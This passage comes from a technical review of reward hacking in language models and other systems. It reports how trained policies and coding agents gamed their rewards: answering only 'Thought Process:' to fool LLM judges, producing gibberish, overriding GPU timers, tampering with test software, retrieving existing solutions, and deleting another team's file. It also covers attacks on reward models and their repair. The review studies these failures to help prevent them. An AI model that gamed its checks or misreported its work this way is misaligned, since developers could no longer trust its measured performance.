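This is some of the clearest evidence that a reward model can have serious flaws that ordinary training seldom finds, at least within a few hundred steps. The attacking policy reached these flaws from a normal chat model, but it had an extra incentive to find them. The results are weak evidence about the tail of the error, because an attack succeeds if a bad response outscores an ordinary one, which may take an error of only a point or two.

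The weaknesses differed between models. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to others, and attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other. This is weaker evidence for averaging several reward models than it first appears, because the method searches for responses on which two models disagree. In the attack on the larger Nemotron model, the second model was the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron, so the search was designed to find attacks that did not transfer to it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss responses that all the models overrate.

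They also measured whether disagreement between two reward models predicts true value. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on responses from the attacking policy. This fits a separate regime better than uniform noise, although the attack selected for disagreement and so probably strengthened the correlation.

### Retraining on the failures

A developer can add the overrated responses that a search finds to the training data, as the worse response in new comparisons. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such pairs, trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked it again and repeated the process. After two rounds, their attack no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving on the initial model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary one. Accuracy on RewardBench rose slightly, from 83.3%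 to 84.0%.

This method improved the best policy only slightly, so its main benefit was that training went wrong later. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse. The researchers suspect that the attacks are too similar to one another and that the reward model overfits to them. The procedure used three times as much compute as ordinary RLHF.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) found failures more efficiently by using the reward model to steer a language model as it wrote. At each step, the language model proposed its five most likely next tokens, and the method chose among them based on both their likelihood and their effect on the score. To find overrated bad responses, it used a language model trained to prefer bad answers and favoured high scores. To find underrated good responses, it favoured low scores. In one example, rewriting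 a bad answer with misspellings raised its score from 2.84 to 6.03, above the preferred answer's 3.38.

Allowing ten or more candidate tokens instead of five found more bad responses that the reward model overrated, but made the text less readable. This is modest but direct evidence that such responses are easier to find when the text is less probable.

Pathmanathan and Huang enlarged the training data by about 10% with corrected examples of odd inputs and retrained the reward model from scratch. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on another. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so those drops amount to 3 and 9 pairs and could be due to chance. When they instead trained the existing reward model further on the corrected examples alone, its accuracy on ordinary comparisons in the second dataset fell to 51.51%, barely better than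 guessing.

The retrained models were more robust on average to padding, repetition and misspelling, and slightly less robust to odd capitalization. However, the test altered good responses and measured how often their scores dropped too far, whereas reward hacking depends on bad responses scoring too high. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that their method makes a reward model robust in general.

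*HARVE* (2026) edits a reward model without retraining it, by changing w, the weights that the model's last step gives to its internal features h. The researchers compared good responses with versions that exploit the reward model and identified the directions in which h differs between them. They then removed the part of w that lies along those directions, which leaves w − Pw, where P is the projection onto them. Moving h any distance along those directions then has no effect on the reward.

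The method suits the problem described at the start, where comparisons leave the weights unconstrained in some directions. It removes the effect of a whole direction, whereas retraining lowers the scores of particular examples and relies on the network to generalize. On eight reward models, the edit improved resistance to exploits more than fine-tuning did and preserved general ability. But the researchers had to know which kinds of exploit to look for. Their benchmark contains 1,203 pairs covering only 13 patterns of exploitation, and the edit changes the score only along directions that the examples reveal.

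### Whether the errors disappear or move

A reward model trained against one attack may resist that attack but remain vulnerable to others. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested this by training reward models against some attacks and then testing them on several. Their main reward model had 3 billion parameters. They took 100 prompts, each with one good and three bad responses, and edited each bad response until it outscored the good one, for up to 512 steps.

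The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, with the average number of steps in brackets. Failed attacks count as 512 steps. Combined training used spelling and word edits, gradient-guided swaps, inserted sentences and small disturbances to the model's internal representation of tokens.

| Attack | No special training | Trained on gradient-guided swaps | Combined training |
|---|---|---|---|
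| Simple spelling and word edits | 93.3% (98) | 73.7% (226) | 62.7% (276) |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 95.3% (94) | 68.3% (258) | 64.7% (272) |
| Swaps suggested by a language model | 99.3% (49) | 97.0% (76) | 97.0% (83) |
| Unrelated sentence added to a good response | 2.33% | 2.04% | 0.03% |

(The last attack has a different test. It succeeds if the added sentence raises the score at all.)

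Retraining made the first two attacks less successful and almost eliminated the last. Swaps suggested by a language model, which produce the most readable text and were not included in the combined training, still succeeded 97% of the time, although they needed more steps. This attack had also worked before the training, so these errors had perhaps not moved. The closest example of errors moving came from models that rank search results, where training against inserted text made the three editing attacks slightly more successful.

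The 97% may exaggerate the problem. The test counts any edited response that scores higher than the good one, even if the edits improved the response. A language model that suggests plausible words could improve a bad answer, especially over 50 or more steps.

The figures also depend on the size of the search. Each attack could try up to 256 candidates per step, or about 131,000 in all. In a separate test on a document-retrieval model, Tamber and colleagues found that retraining appeared to help much more against a search about one-sixteenth that size. The finding that a repaired model defeats its original attack after two rounds may also depend on how large the search was.

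Making a reward model larger or training it on more data doesn't reliably make it harder to fool. Tamber and colleagues attacked three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, which was trained on 26 million comparisons. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally harder to fool than the 1-billion and 8-billion versions, and attacks that added sentences succeeded more often on larger models.

Retraining left many of the reward model's errors in place, but it still improved the policies. Tamber and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama policies against reward models of the same size, with and without the combined training. The policies trained against the repaired reward model stayed closer to the base policy. A separate language model judged their answers better in 46.3% of comparisons and worse in 42.6% at β = 0.01, and better in 46.1% and worse in 39.9% at β = 0.02. The improvement is small,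 but it suggests that a reward model doesn't have to withstand every search to be a safer target for training.

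## Language models trained against flawed rewards

Ordinary training starts from a base policy that already writes sensible text, and it can only reinforce outputs that the policy produces during training. Some reward flaws found by search therefore never matter in training, while others come to dominate the policy's outputs within a few hundred updates. In most published failures, the rewards had no heavy tail.

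### Over-optimized summaries

In the best-known early case, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies to summarize Reddit posts, using an early reward model with 1.3 billion parameters. They varied the KL penalty to change how strongly each policy was optimized, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

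OpenAI's companion page, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, shows three summaries of a post by a 28-year-old man who wants to take up gymnastics. The first comes from the policy before optimization. The second, at a KL divergence of 9 nats, is fluent and keeps the main facts. The third, at about 260 nats, describes a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby, with bad effects "thoght wise". The paper's other samples from an over-optimized policy repeat much the same phrases in summaries about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent. Stiennon and colleagues note that these summaries still convey the rough gist of each post, so the policy was still summarizing, despite the strange wording.

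A divergence of 260 nats is very large for a summary of at most 48 tokens, at about 5.4 nats per token. That is roughly half the surprisal per token of the text that Kwa and colleagues found by search. If 260 nats is typical of individual summaries, the base policy would write something in this dialect no more than about once in 10¹¹³ attempts. OpenAI reports training for a million episodes, and a million samples from the base policy would usually miss any kind of output with a surprisal much above 14 nats. The policy must therefore have moved toward the dialect gradually, with each change in wording making the next one more likely.

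The reward models also had a much more ordinary flaw, a bias toward longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model did so only 62.6% of the time. The policies learned to write the longest summaries allowed. People also tended to prefer longer summaries, so the added length was partly a real improvement. Controlling for length lowered the larger policy's win rate from 70% to 65%.

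A KL penalty limits how far a policy moves from its starting point, but it may not make the policy any better at a given distance. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the true score depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached, not on the size of the penalty. A stronger penalty therefore had about the same effect as stopping early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

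### Small flaws in accurate rewards

In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) built reward models with known flaws and observed how the flaws affected training. In three experiments, a very small language model had to complete a partly filled Sudoku grid, and the reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the finished grid was valid. In a fourth, a larger model summarized groups of news articles, and a classifier estimated whether the articles supported each summary.

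| Task | Flaw in the reward model's training data | Test accuracy | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 0.05% of the grids end in 7 and are wrongly labelled valid | 99.3% | About 85% of outputs end in 7, and under 15% are valid |
| Sudoku | 99.9% of the invalid grids repeat a number in the last nine cells | 99.9% | 92.8% of early outputs without such a repeat are invalid |
| Sudoku | Every grid ends in 1 | 96.5% | Under 10% of outputs are valid |
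| Summaries | No summary is shorter than 7 tokens | 79% | Over 90% of summaries have at most 2 tokens |

The first experiment used a million grids, half labelled valid and half labelled invalid. Those labelled valid included 500 invalid grids that ended in 7, and no other grid in the data ended in 7. Pang and colleagues then tested the classifier on 1,000 complete but invalid grids ending in 7, and it accepted all of them. During training, the policy's average reward rose above 0.8, which should have meant that more than 80% of its grids were valid. A model trained to imitate the grids labelled valid, without reinforcement learning, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

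These rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the error cannot exceed 1 and its tail is as light as possible. The experiment is an example, with a trained model, of the mismatch described earlier between low average error and high regret.

The flaw was also easy to find in training. One in a thousand of the grids labelled valid ended in 7, so a policy that imitated them would produce that ending about as often, a surprisal of only 6.9 nats. On a grid that the base policy can't complete, an output ending in 7 earns almost 1 and any other output earns almost 0. Even with β = 0.1, the strongest penalty that Pang and colleagues tried on Sudoku, the ideal policy would favour ending in 7 by about 22 to 1.

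But on a grid that the base policy can usually complete, a valid answer also earns a reward of almost 1 and is hundreds of times more likely, so the ideal policy would keep giving valid answers there. If the trained policy began about as accurate as the imitation model, it therefore exploited the flaw much more widely than the ideal policy would have, probably because the flaw was easier to learn. Ending in 7 works on every grid, while a model with 43,000 parameters may have been too small to learn to solve more Sudokus.

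The second Sudoku experiment had no labelling errors. Almost every invalid grid in the data repeated a number near the end, so the classifier could do very well by checking for repeats. Once the policy had learned to avoid repeats, its wrong answers scored an average of 0.983, compared with 0.999 for correct ones.

Similar flaws occur in data that nobody designed to mislead. Pang and colleagues trained a Chinese-to-English translation model with a reward for each token, based on errors that experts had marked in other translations. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as free of error, presumably because bad translations usually contain worse faults than an ellipsis. During training, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose above three quarters. BLEU, a standard measure of similarity to human translations, was 23.1 before reinforcement learning and never exceeded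 21.0 in these runs.

In another run, the policy began putting the word "conduct" where it made no sense. The word made up only 0.01% of the tokens in the expert data, but about 95% of its occurrences had no error marked. In a third run, the policy favoured "in accordance with". Pang and colleagues suspect that banning particular tokens would lead the policy to others that may be harder to interpret.

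### Near-empty and repetitive outputs

In the last two rows of the table, training led the policy to outputs unlike anything in the reward model's data. When every training grid ended in 1, the classifier wrongly accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 that ended in another number. The test set also had no grids ending in other numbers, so the high test accuracy did not reveal these errors.

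The two-token summaries are a less clear-cut error. A summary that short makes hardly any claims, so the articles may well support it, as Pang and colleagues acknowledge. If so, the classifier measured support correctly, and its score was wrong only as a measure of usefulness.

A KL penalty does little to prevent very short outputs, because the divergence adds up over tokens. A two-token output involves only three choices, including the choice to stop. Even if the base policy gave each choice a probability of 1%, the output's surprisal would be only 13.8 nats. With β = 0.05, the penalty for always producing it would be about 0.7, which is less than the full range of the reward.

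Pang and colleagues also saw repetition when they trained a German-to-English translation model against BLEURT, a neural network that predicts experts' ratings of translations. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations used to train BLEURT were highly repetitive, meaning that more than 40% of their three-token sequences were repeats. As the translation model's BLEURT score rose, its translations of long passages became more repetitive, and this remained a problem even with a strong penalty (a large β).

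BLEURT gave highly repetitive translations of these passages an average score of 42.7 and those with little repetition 42.3, so the score alone doesn't explain why repetition spread. The policy's own tendency to continue repetitions probably contributed, since an output the base policy would also write adds little KL divergence. Pang and colleagues note that models trained only to imitate human text are often already biased toward translations that are too short or repetitive, and a penalty that pulls a policy back toward such a model can't remove these faults.

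### Answers that a judge accepts

For questions with known answers, developers often use a second language model to judge whether each response matches a reference answer. The policy receives a reward of 1 if the judge finds a match and 0 otherwise.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a training run that collapsed under such a reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 30,000 questions, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge and β = 0.01. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while its KL divergence rose sharply. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of the trained policy's responses consisted only of "Thought Process:", and most of the rest announced a step-by-step solution without giving one. The judge accepted about 90% of them.

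This exploit is close to normal behaviour, because "Thought process:" is a natural way to begin an answer and the policy only had to learn to stop there. The flaw was also broad, as the judge accepted the phrase 67% to 91% of the time on five sets of questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o was harder to fool, but it accepted a single blank space as the answer to 36% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Tiwari and colleagues' policy found nearly the same exploit in a different kind of reward model. It learned to write only that it would solve the problem step by step.

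Other runs have produced much stranger outputs. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained another 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. A program checked each answer, and a 1.5-billion-parameter language model rechecked those the program rejected. Fine-tuning the smaller model raised the share of correct answers it recognized from 49% to 62% and made its acceptances more reliable. After about 450 iterations of training against the fine-tuned checker, the reward surged while GPT-4o's assessment of the policy's answers fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of meaningless text.

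Ordinary training can therefore reach gibberish from a normal base policy, but it doesn't always exploit an existing flaw. When Huang and colleagues used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning, they saw no reward hacking, even though gibberish fooled the model in 20.8% of tests and empty symbols in 23.6%. After fine-tuning, these figures were 10.6% and 29.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies weren't strong enough to exploit the model before it was fine-tuned.

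The prompts may offer another explanation. Huang and colleagues included the question in their fine-tuned verifiers' prompts, and Zhao and colleagues found that judges are much easier to fool on mathematics when the prompt includes it. Removing the question lowered their 72-billion-parameter judge's false acceptance rate on the grade-school problems from 88% to zero. They suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the policy's.

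Huang and colleagues found that a verifier that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning was much more robust. When they trained a model against it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout, and accuracy did not collapse. Zhao and colleagues also found that a specialized judge that reasons step by step accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer on 87% of one set of competition problems, while specialized judges that answer directly almost never did. The judges also differed in their training data, so whether they reason first may not be the only cause.

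Zhao and colleagues made their own judges more robust by training them on 20,000 additional examples, each the opening sentence of a solution labelled as a wrong answer. The 7-billion-parameter judge had an average false acceptance rate of 0.1%, compared with 1.1% for a similar judge trained without these examples and 12.6% for the model that both started from. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on ordinary answers.

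Policies can also start exploiting a judge late in training, after a long period of real improvement. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy whose reward depends on a judge's answers to questions about each response. Accuracy on reasoning problems first rose and levelled off. After much more training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, and the policy's reasoning became formulaic and unrelated to the task. Giving the judge the correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. It isn't obvious why so few are enough, since an exploit would still succeed on the other 99%.

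*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses a similar safeguard when training a model to predict how software environments will respond to an agent's actions. The model can raise a judge's score by praising its own prediction, so part of the reward comes from a program that checks the answer.

### Habits that spread through fluent text

Over-optimizing against a preference reward model often produces fluent text. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on two tasks, counselling patients and writing short stories. Each run used about 100,000 responses over 200 updates.

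In both tasks, the reward kept rising while quality on a separate benchmark rose and then fell. The counselling score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and the writing score fell from 58.9 to 54.8. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

One reply that begins with "Okay" is harmless, and one story set in a distant galaxy may be good, but the policy repeats these choices everywhere, and a reward model that scores one response at a time can't detect the repetition. The definition X = U − V doesn't capture this kind of error well because it treats error as a property of a single output. Every story might deserve its score when read alone, and the collection would still be much worse than the average score suggests.

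Baldo and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the reward during training. Every five updates, a larger language model searched 32 recent responses for undesirable habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and wrote a penalty for at most one new habit. A judge then subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each penalized habit it found in a response. The final benchmark scores with this method were 3.80 and 60.5. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew as before until a penalty explicitly covered it. Retraining the reward model on the discovered habits did not stop the policy from exploiting it.

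Degenerate text can also appear in small amounts within normal writing. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports on a 4-billion-parameter model trained to write stories that a judge scored against a list of written criteria. The model's score for repeated phrases rose from 11.5 to 13.6, while a different training method lowered it to 7.5. Stray symbols also appeared in the middle of ordinary sentences in some stories. This is much milder than a policy that writes only gibberish, but the symbols could be a first step toward one if the judge rewarded them.

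### How training reaches an exploit

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares models that handle both images and text before and after reinforcement learning, and concludes that training creates new failures. In cases where the trained model earned a higher proxy reward than the original, a more reliable evaluator rejected a larger share of the trained model's responses than it did overall. This shows that the gains in reward came disproportionately from flawed responses. However, the original model might have occasionally produced similar responses, so training may only have made an existing exploit more frequent.

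To exploit a flaw, a policy must either sample the exploit directly or approach it through intermediate outputs whose rewards rise. A simple model shows how difficult the direct route is. Suppose the policy has a separate adjustable number for each possible output, as in the proof by Shang and colleagues, and training follows the exact gradient of the mean reward. If an exploit has probability p, its reward is Δ above the others, and the others all earn about the same, then for small p

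dp/dt ≈ Δ · p².

One factor of p appears because the policy learns about an output in proportion to how often it produces that output. The other appears because a given change in the adjustable number changes a small probability only slightly. If the exploit starts at probability p₀, it takes over after a time of about 1/(Δ · p₀), where time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates.

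The table compares this with the ideal policy under a KL penalty. The second column gives the reward advantage at which the exploit makes up half of the ideal policy's output when β = 0.1. The third gives the reward advantage needed for gradient training to reach the exploit within a time of 1,000.

| Starting probability | Advantage needed, ideal policy | Advantage needed, gradient training |
|---|---|---|
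| 1 in 1,000 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.4 | 1,000 |
| e⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10 | 2.7 × 10⁴⁰ |

For the ideal policy, the required advantage grows with the logarithm of the exploit's rarity, while for gradient training it grows in direct proportion to the rarity, as under a chi-squared penalty. A common flaw therefore needs only a small advantage, but no realistic reward gives a large enough advantage to an isolated string with a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰. Real training uses samples, so the policy learns nothing about the isolated string's reward until it produces the string, which makes the string even harder to find.

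Reinforcing one output of a neural network also makes similar outputs more likely, because outputs share parameters, which makes the gradual route possible. Suppose an exploit combines ten changes in style, each of which the base policy makes independently 1% of the time. The base policy would make all ten together once in 10²⁰ samples, a surprisal of 46 nats. But if each change raises the reward by itself, the policy needs only about 100 samples to find the first one. Once that change is common, it needs about 100 more to find the next.

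The summarization policy probably developed its dialect in this way, since each abbreviation or stock phrase could raise the score a little while the summary stayed readable. This route would probably be blocked for a fluent policy trained against the Skywork reward models, because they give most gibberish low scores.

Sharing parameters also favours exploits that work on every prompt. A string that works on only one question is reinforced only when that question comes up and the policy happens to write the string, whereas every question can reinforce "Thought Process:". This helps explain how the policy of Zhao and colleagues could settle on one empty reply in a single pass through 30,000 questions. The ideal policy under a yes-or-no reward would keep the base policy's relative probabilities among the answers that the judge accepts, so it would favour the empty reply only on questions where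 the base policy was more likely to write it than a correct answer.

Whether training reinforces an exploit also depends on how often the exploit works. Many training methods, including the one that Baldo and colleagues used, compare each response's reward with the average reward for the same prompt. An exploit that works 20% of the time therefore becomes less likely on problems that the policy already solves half of the time, but more likely on problems that it never solves. This could be another reason why Huang and colleagues saw no exploitation of their original verifier, since most of its false acceptances may have been too unreliable to beat honest attempts. By contrast, the judge in the collapsed run accepted the empty reply more often than a 7-billion-parameter model is likely to answer difficult questions correctly.

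A policy can also first use an exploit by accident. Answers to mathematics problems contain many braces because LaTeX uses them to mark the final answer. A policy could easily write a stray opening brace in place of the answer and be rewarded when the verifier accepts it. Gibberish is harder to explain, but a policy that sometimes produces it on hard problems would soon be rewarded if the verifier accepts roughly one in ten gibberish answers.

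### Whether extreme rewards would stand out

The objection mentioned earlier, from a reader's comment on the 2024 blog post about catastrophic Goodhart, also depends on the need for sampling. The reader argued that if rare rewards were large enough to steer training, developers would notice them as outliers. The reader allowed one exception but considered it much more speculative. A model might work out its reward function and produce a high-scoring output that it had never tried in training.

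The author who replied called the criticism fair. The author was mainly concerned about future training methods that would optimize better in situations a model never meets directly, and whose internal workings people could not inspect. For example, an agent might simulate situations internally and learn from them without ever producing a complete output that developers could score. The author admitted having no particular sense that the field was moving in that direction.

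The objection is strong for the heavy-tailed policy itself. Baldo and colleagues used batches of 512 responses, so an extreme reward that occurred once in every 1,000 outputs would appear in about every second update.

Some training methods also limit the effect of one extreme reward. The original version of GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares a group of responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one of 16 responses earns r and the others earn 0, the average is r/16 and the standard deviation is r√15/16. The high-scoring response then has an adjusted reward of √15, or about 3.9, whether r is 1 or 1,000. Training can still make the overrated output more common, but policies no longer benefit from the enormous size of a rare reward. Baldo and colleagues leave out the division, so their version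 does not have this limit.

But watching for outliers would not have caught most of the failures described above. The Sudoku rewards could not exceed 1, and the judges gave exactly 1 to both correct answers and exploits. In the summarization work, OpenAI found that even its best samples had roughly the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of human-written summaries, so their scores were within the range of human text. When a moderate error works on almost every prompt, the average reward rises steadily, as it does in successful training.

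Other measurements did show that something was wrong. In the run that collapsed to "Thought Process:", response length and KL divergence changed abruptly. Huang and colleagues found their problem by having GPT-4o assess answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint, and Stiennon and colleagues relied on human comparisons. Baldo and colleagues looked for repeated habits, which works best once a habit is fairly common. They required evidence from at least two prompts, and a habit in 1% of responses has about a 4% chance of appearing at least twice in a sample of 32, compared with over 80% for a habit in 10% of responses.

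## Exploits in games, simulators and coding tasks

A program can also compute the reward, for example by reading a game score, a simulated force or the result of a software test. Exploiting a bug in such a program can yield far more reward than doing the task as intended. The best-known cases come from evolutionary methods, which have no base policy and no KL penalty, so they show how large these errors can get but not how well a penalty would have contained them.

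### Almost a million points in Q*bert

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy to train neural networks to play eight Atari games. In each round, the method makes 798 randomly altered copies of a network, plays the game once with each, and averages the 50 best copies to form the next network. They ran the method three times for each Atari game and tested each final network on 30 playthroughs with slightly different openings.

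In Q*bert, where the player hops between platforms, the three runs averaged 5,850, 6,625 and 8,000 points after the equivalent of one hour. After five hours the averages were 5,137, 16,673 and 263,242. The highest average came from a bug. The network completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The platforms blinked and the score climbed to almost a million without the game moving on to the second level, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why.

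The same network scored poorly in 22 of its 30 test games, so its average implies a score of about 970,000 points in each of the other eight. The reported standard deviation of 433,050 is consistent with two clusters of scores, one at a few thousand points and one near a million.

The score was bounded only because the researchers ended every game after 25,000 steps. The bug added roughly 40 points per step, so a longer game would presumably have produced a proportionally higher score. Like the running total in the repetition example, such a reward can still have an exponential tail, so even an exploit that adds a million points doesn't necessarily make the tail heavy.

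Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not report how often untrained networks triggered the bug. It was evidently hard to find, since two of their three long runs ended without it, as did three more with a similar method from OpenAI. The size of the payout also had little effect on how the bug spread, because the method uses only the ranking of the copies. The best copy supplies about 8% of the next network whether it leads by one point or by a million, so a bug worth 20,000 points might have spread just as well.

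### Simulators with a perfect score

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an exploit that was much easier to find. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to control the cable that stops aircraft when they land on a carrier. The software adjusted the pressure on two drums attached to the cable, and low-stress landings scored well. Feldt expected evolution to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect solutions almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. The simulator could not store very large numbers and rolled them over to zero, so a controller that braked with enormous force could register no force at all.

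The account omits the scores, but they had a maximum because the force of a landing can't be less than zero. It also omits how many of the first, random controllers triggered the overflow. The speed of the discovery suggests that some did, or came close.

Capping the proxy reward does not cap the error, X = U − V. A controller that tears the aircraft apart on landing has a larger error than one that only damages it, even if both get a perfect score. Kwa and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply here, because it requires a proxy reward with a heavy upper tail. A KL penalty could keep such landings rare, but it would not limit the harm each one did.

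Lehman and colleagues describe simulated creatures that a researcher, Krcah, evolved to jump. Some were about 15 cm tall and rose about 7 cm, but others had grown into towers instead of jumping. Krcah therefore changed the score to the height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some very tall creatures then scored nearly ten times better without jumping, by falling head first so that their feet swung into the air. Taller bodies scored higher, so the maximum score depended on how tall a body the simulator allowed.

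GenProg, which repairs software using an evolutionary algorithm, scored candidate programs by comparing their output with target files. One candidate deleted those files, and the test then gave every candidate a perfect score. The error involves the whole set of outputs rather than a single one, as it did with the stories that nearly all contained "galactic".

These stories can't show how common exploits are. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 of them from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection.

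### Whether real-world rewards have heavier tails

Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails in learned reward models, but they expect that future rewards may have heavy-tailed error because heavy tails are common in the real world. They measured only language reward models, so their expectation about future rewards is an argument by analogy.

Compounding gives the argument a plausible mechanism. Suppose that a trading program can exploit a flaw in a simulated market, and that each use multiplies its balance by 1.05. If the base policy follows each use with another 90% of the time, the chance of k uses falls as 0.9^k while the balance grows as 1.05^k. Then

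P(U > x) ≈ C · x^(−log(1/0.9) / log(1.05)) ≈ C / x^2.2.

This is a power law. Unlike a learned score, the balance can keep compounding for as long as the simulator allows.

However, a heavy-tailed outcome does not imply a heavy-tailed error. If profit is the true goal and the accounts are correct, the error is zero however extreme the profits are. If the accounts overstate every profit by up to 10%, the error can have as heavy a tail as profit, but a program selected for high reported profit still earns at least 90% of the reported amount. A flaw is dangerous when it gives very high reward despite low true value, as in the simulated market.

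Heavy-tailed outcomes also undermine catastrophic Goodhart's assumption that true value is light-tailed. If real profits are heavy-tailed, a small KL divergence no longer limits how much true value can change, for better or worse.

Their theorem about selecting outputs above a high threshold has a similar condition. If the tail of the error distribution falls as 1/x³, the tail of true value must fall faster than 1/x⁴ for selection to become useless. If both tails fall as 1/x³ and error and true value are independent, an extreme total comes from true value about half the time, and the average true value of the selected outputs keeps rising as the threshold rises.

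The real-world argument is therefore a good reason to expect heavy-tailed rewards, but a weaker reason to expect error to dominate them, since that depends on whether flaws produce extreme rewards more often than real successes do.

### Programs scored by speed

Some coding tasks reward speed, usually measured as speedup, the original running time divided by the new one. Speedup has no obvious upper limit. If a flaw made the measured time equally likely to be anything between zero and the original time, the chance of a speedup above x would be 1/x, a tail so heavy that the mean would be infinite.

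*CUDA-L1* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to generate faster programs for graphics chips. The timer measured only work in the chip's main queue, so the 82 of 250 generated programs (32.8%) that moved work to other queues appeared faster than they were. The overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold. If that figure is a simple average and the other programs really ran at one to three times the speed of the originals, the apparent speedup of the programs that exploited the timer averaged about 50-fold.

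*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) sorts such exploits by type for agents writing similar programs. Automated checks rejected 589 submissions (14.5% of the total). The table lists the four most common types. Its last column is inferred from how each type works.

| Exploit | Submissions | Share | What limits the apparent speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating at lower precision | 259 | 6.4% | The chip's speed at that precision |
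| Overriding the timing function | 134 | 3.3% | Only the time that the program chooses to report |
| Hiding work in unrecorded queues | 100 | 2.5% | The work left in the recorded queue |
| Replaying a stored answer | 67 | 1.6% | The time needed to return the answer |

The most common exploit, lowering precision, probably increases reward only modestly because the gain in speed is real but limited. Overriding the timer could produce almost any reward, but was about half as common. These counts don't give the distribution of rewards, so they don't establish a heavy tail. However, they show that agents can reach an exploit with almost no limit on its reward in about 3% of attempts. That combination of frequency and potential reward is far more worrying than anything found in the searches on learned reward models.

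### Coding agents with pass-or-fail rewards

Coding agents usually receive a reward of 1 if their changes pass a set of tests and 0 otherwise. If the true value of the changes also lies between 0 and 1, the error cannot exceed 1, as in the Sudoku experiments. Exploits can then make the average error large only by occurring often.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) measured exploits by a Qwen model on software repair tasks used for training. The researchers had already removed later changes from each project's history and cut network access where a task did not need it, but the model still retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of attempts. Those attempts passed the tests 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. Attempts that tampered with the testing software passed only 41.5% of the time. These differences are correlations, and agents may tamper more often when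 they are stuck on a hard task.

The researchers then compared reinforcement learning on test results alone with training that also penalized shortcuts that a monitor flagged. The table gives averages over three benchmarks.

| Attempts | Test results alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
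| Used a flagged shortcut, passed or not | 37.8% | 1.3% |

A developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the policy that cheated. During training without the monitor, the pass rate could keep rising while a growing share of passes relied on shortcuts. Passes without shortcuts fell sharply late in the run.

### What cheating rates measure

Cheating rates differ widely between current models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives Gray Swan's figures for two other models as 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 also scored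 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%.

These rates measure how often agents cheat, not how much reward the cheating earned, so they don't measure reward error. Gray Swan's definition also includes crossing a boundary, which doesn't have to exploit a scoring flaw. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using.

Cheating is also hard to detect. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in agents' records, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise describes its figures as detections by its current tool, not as absolute claims about any model.

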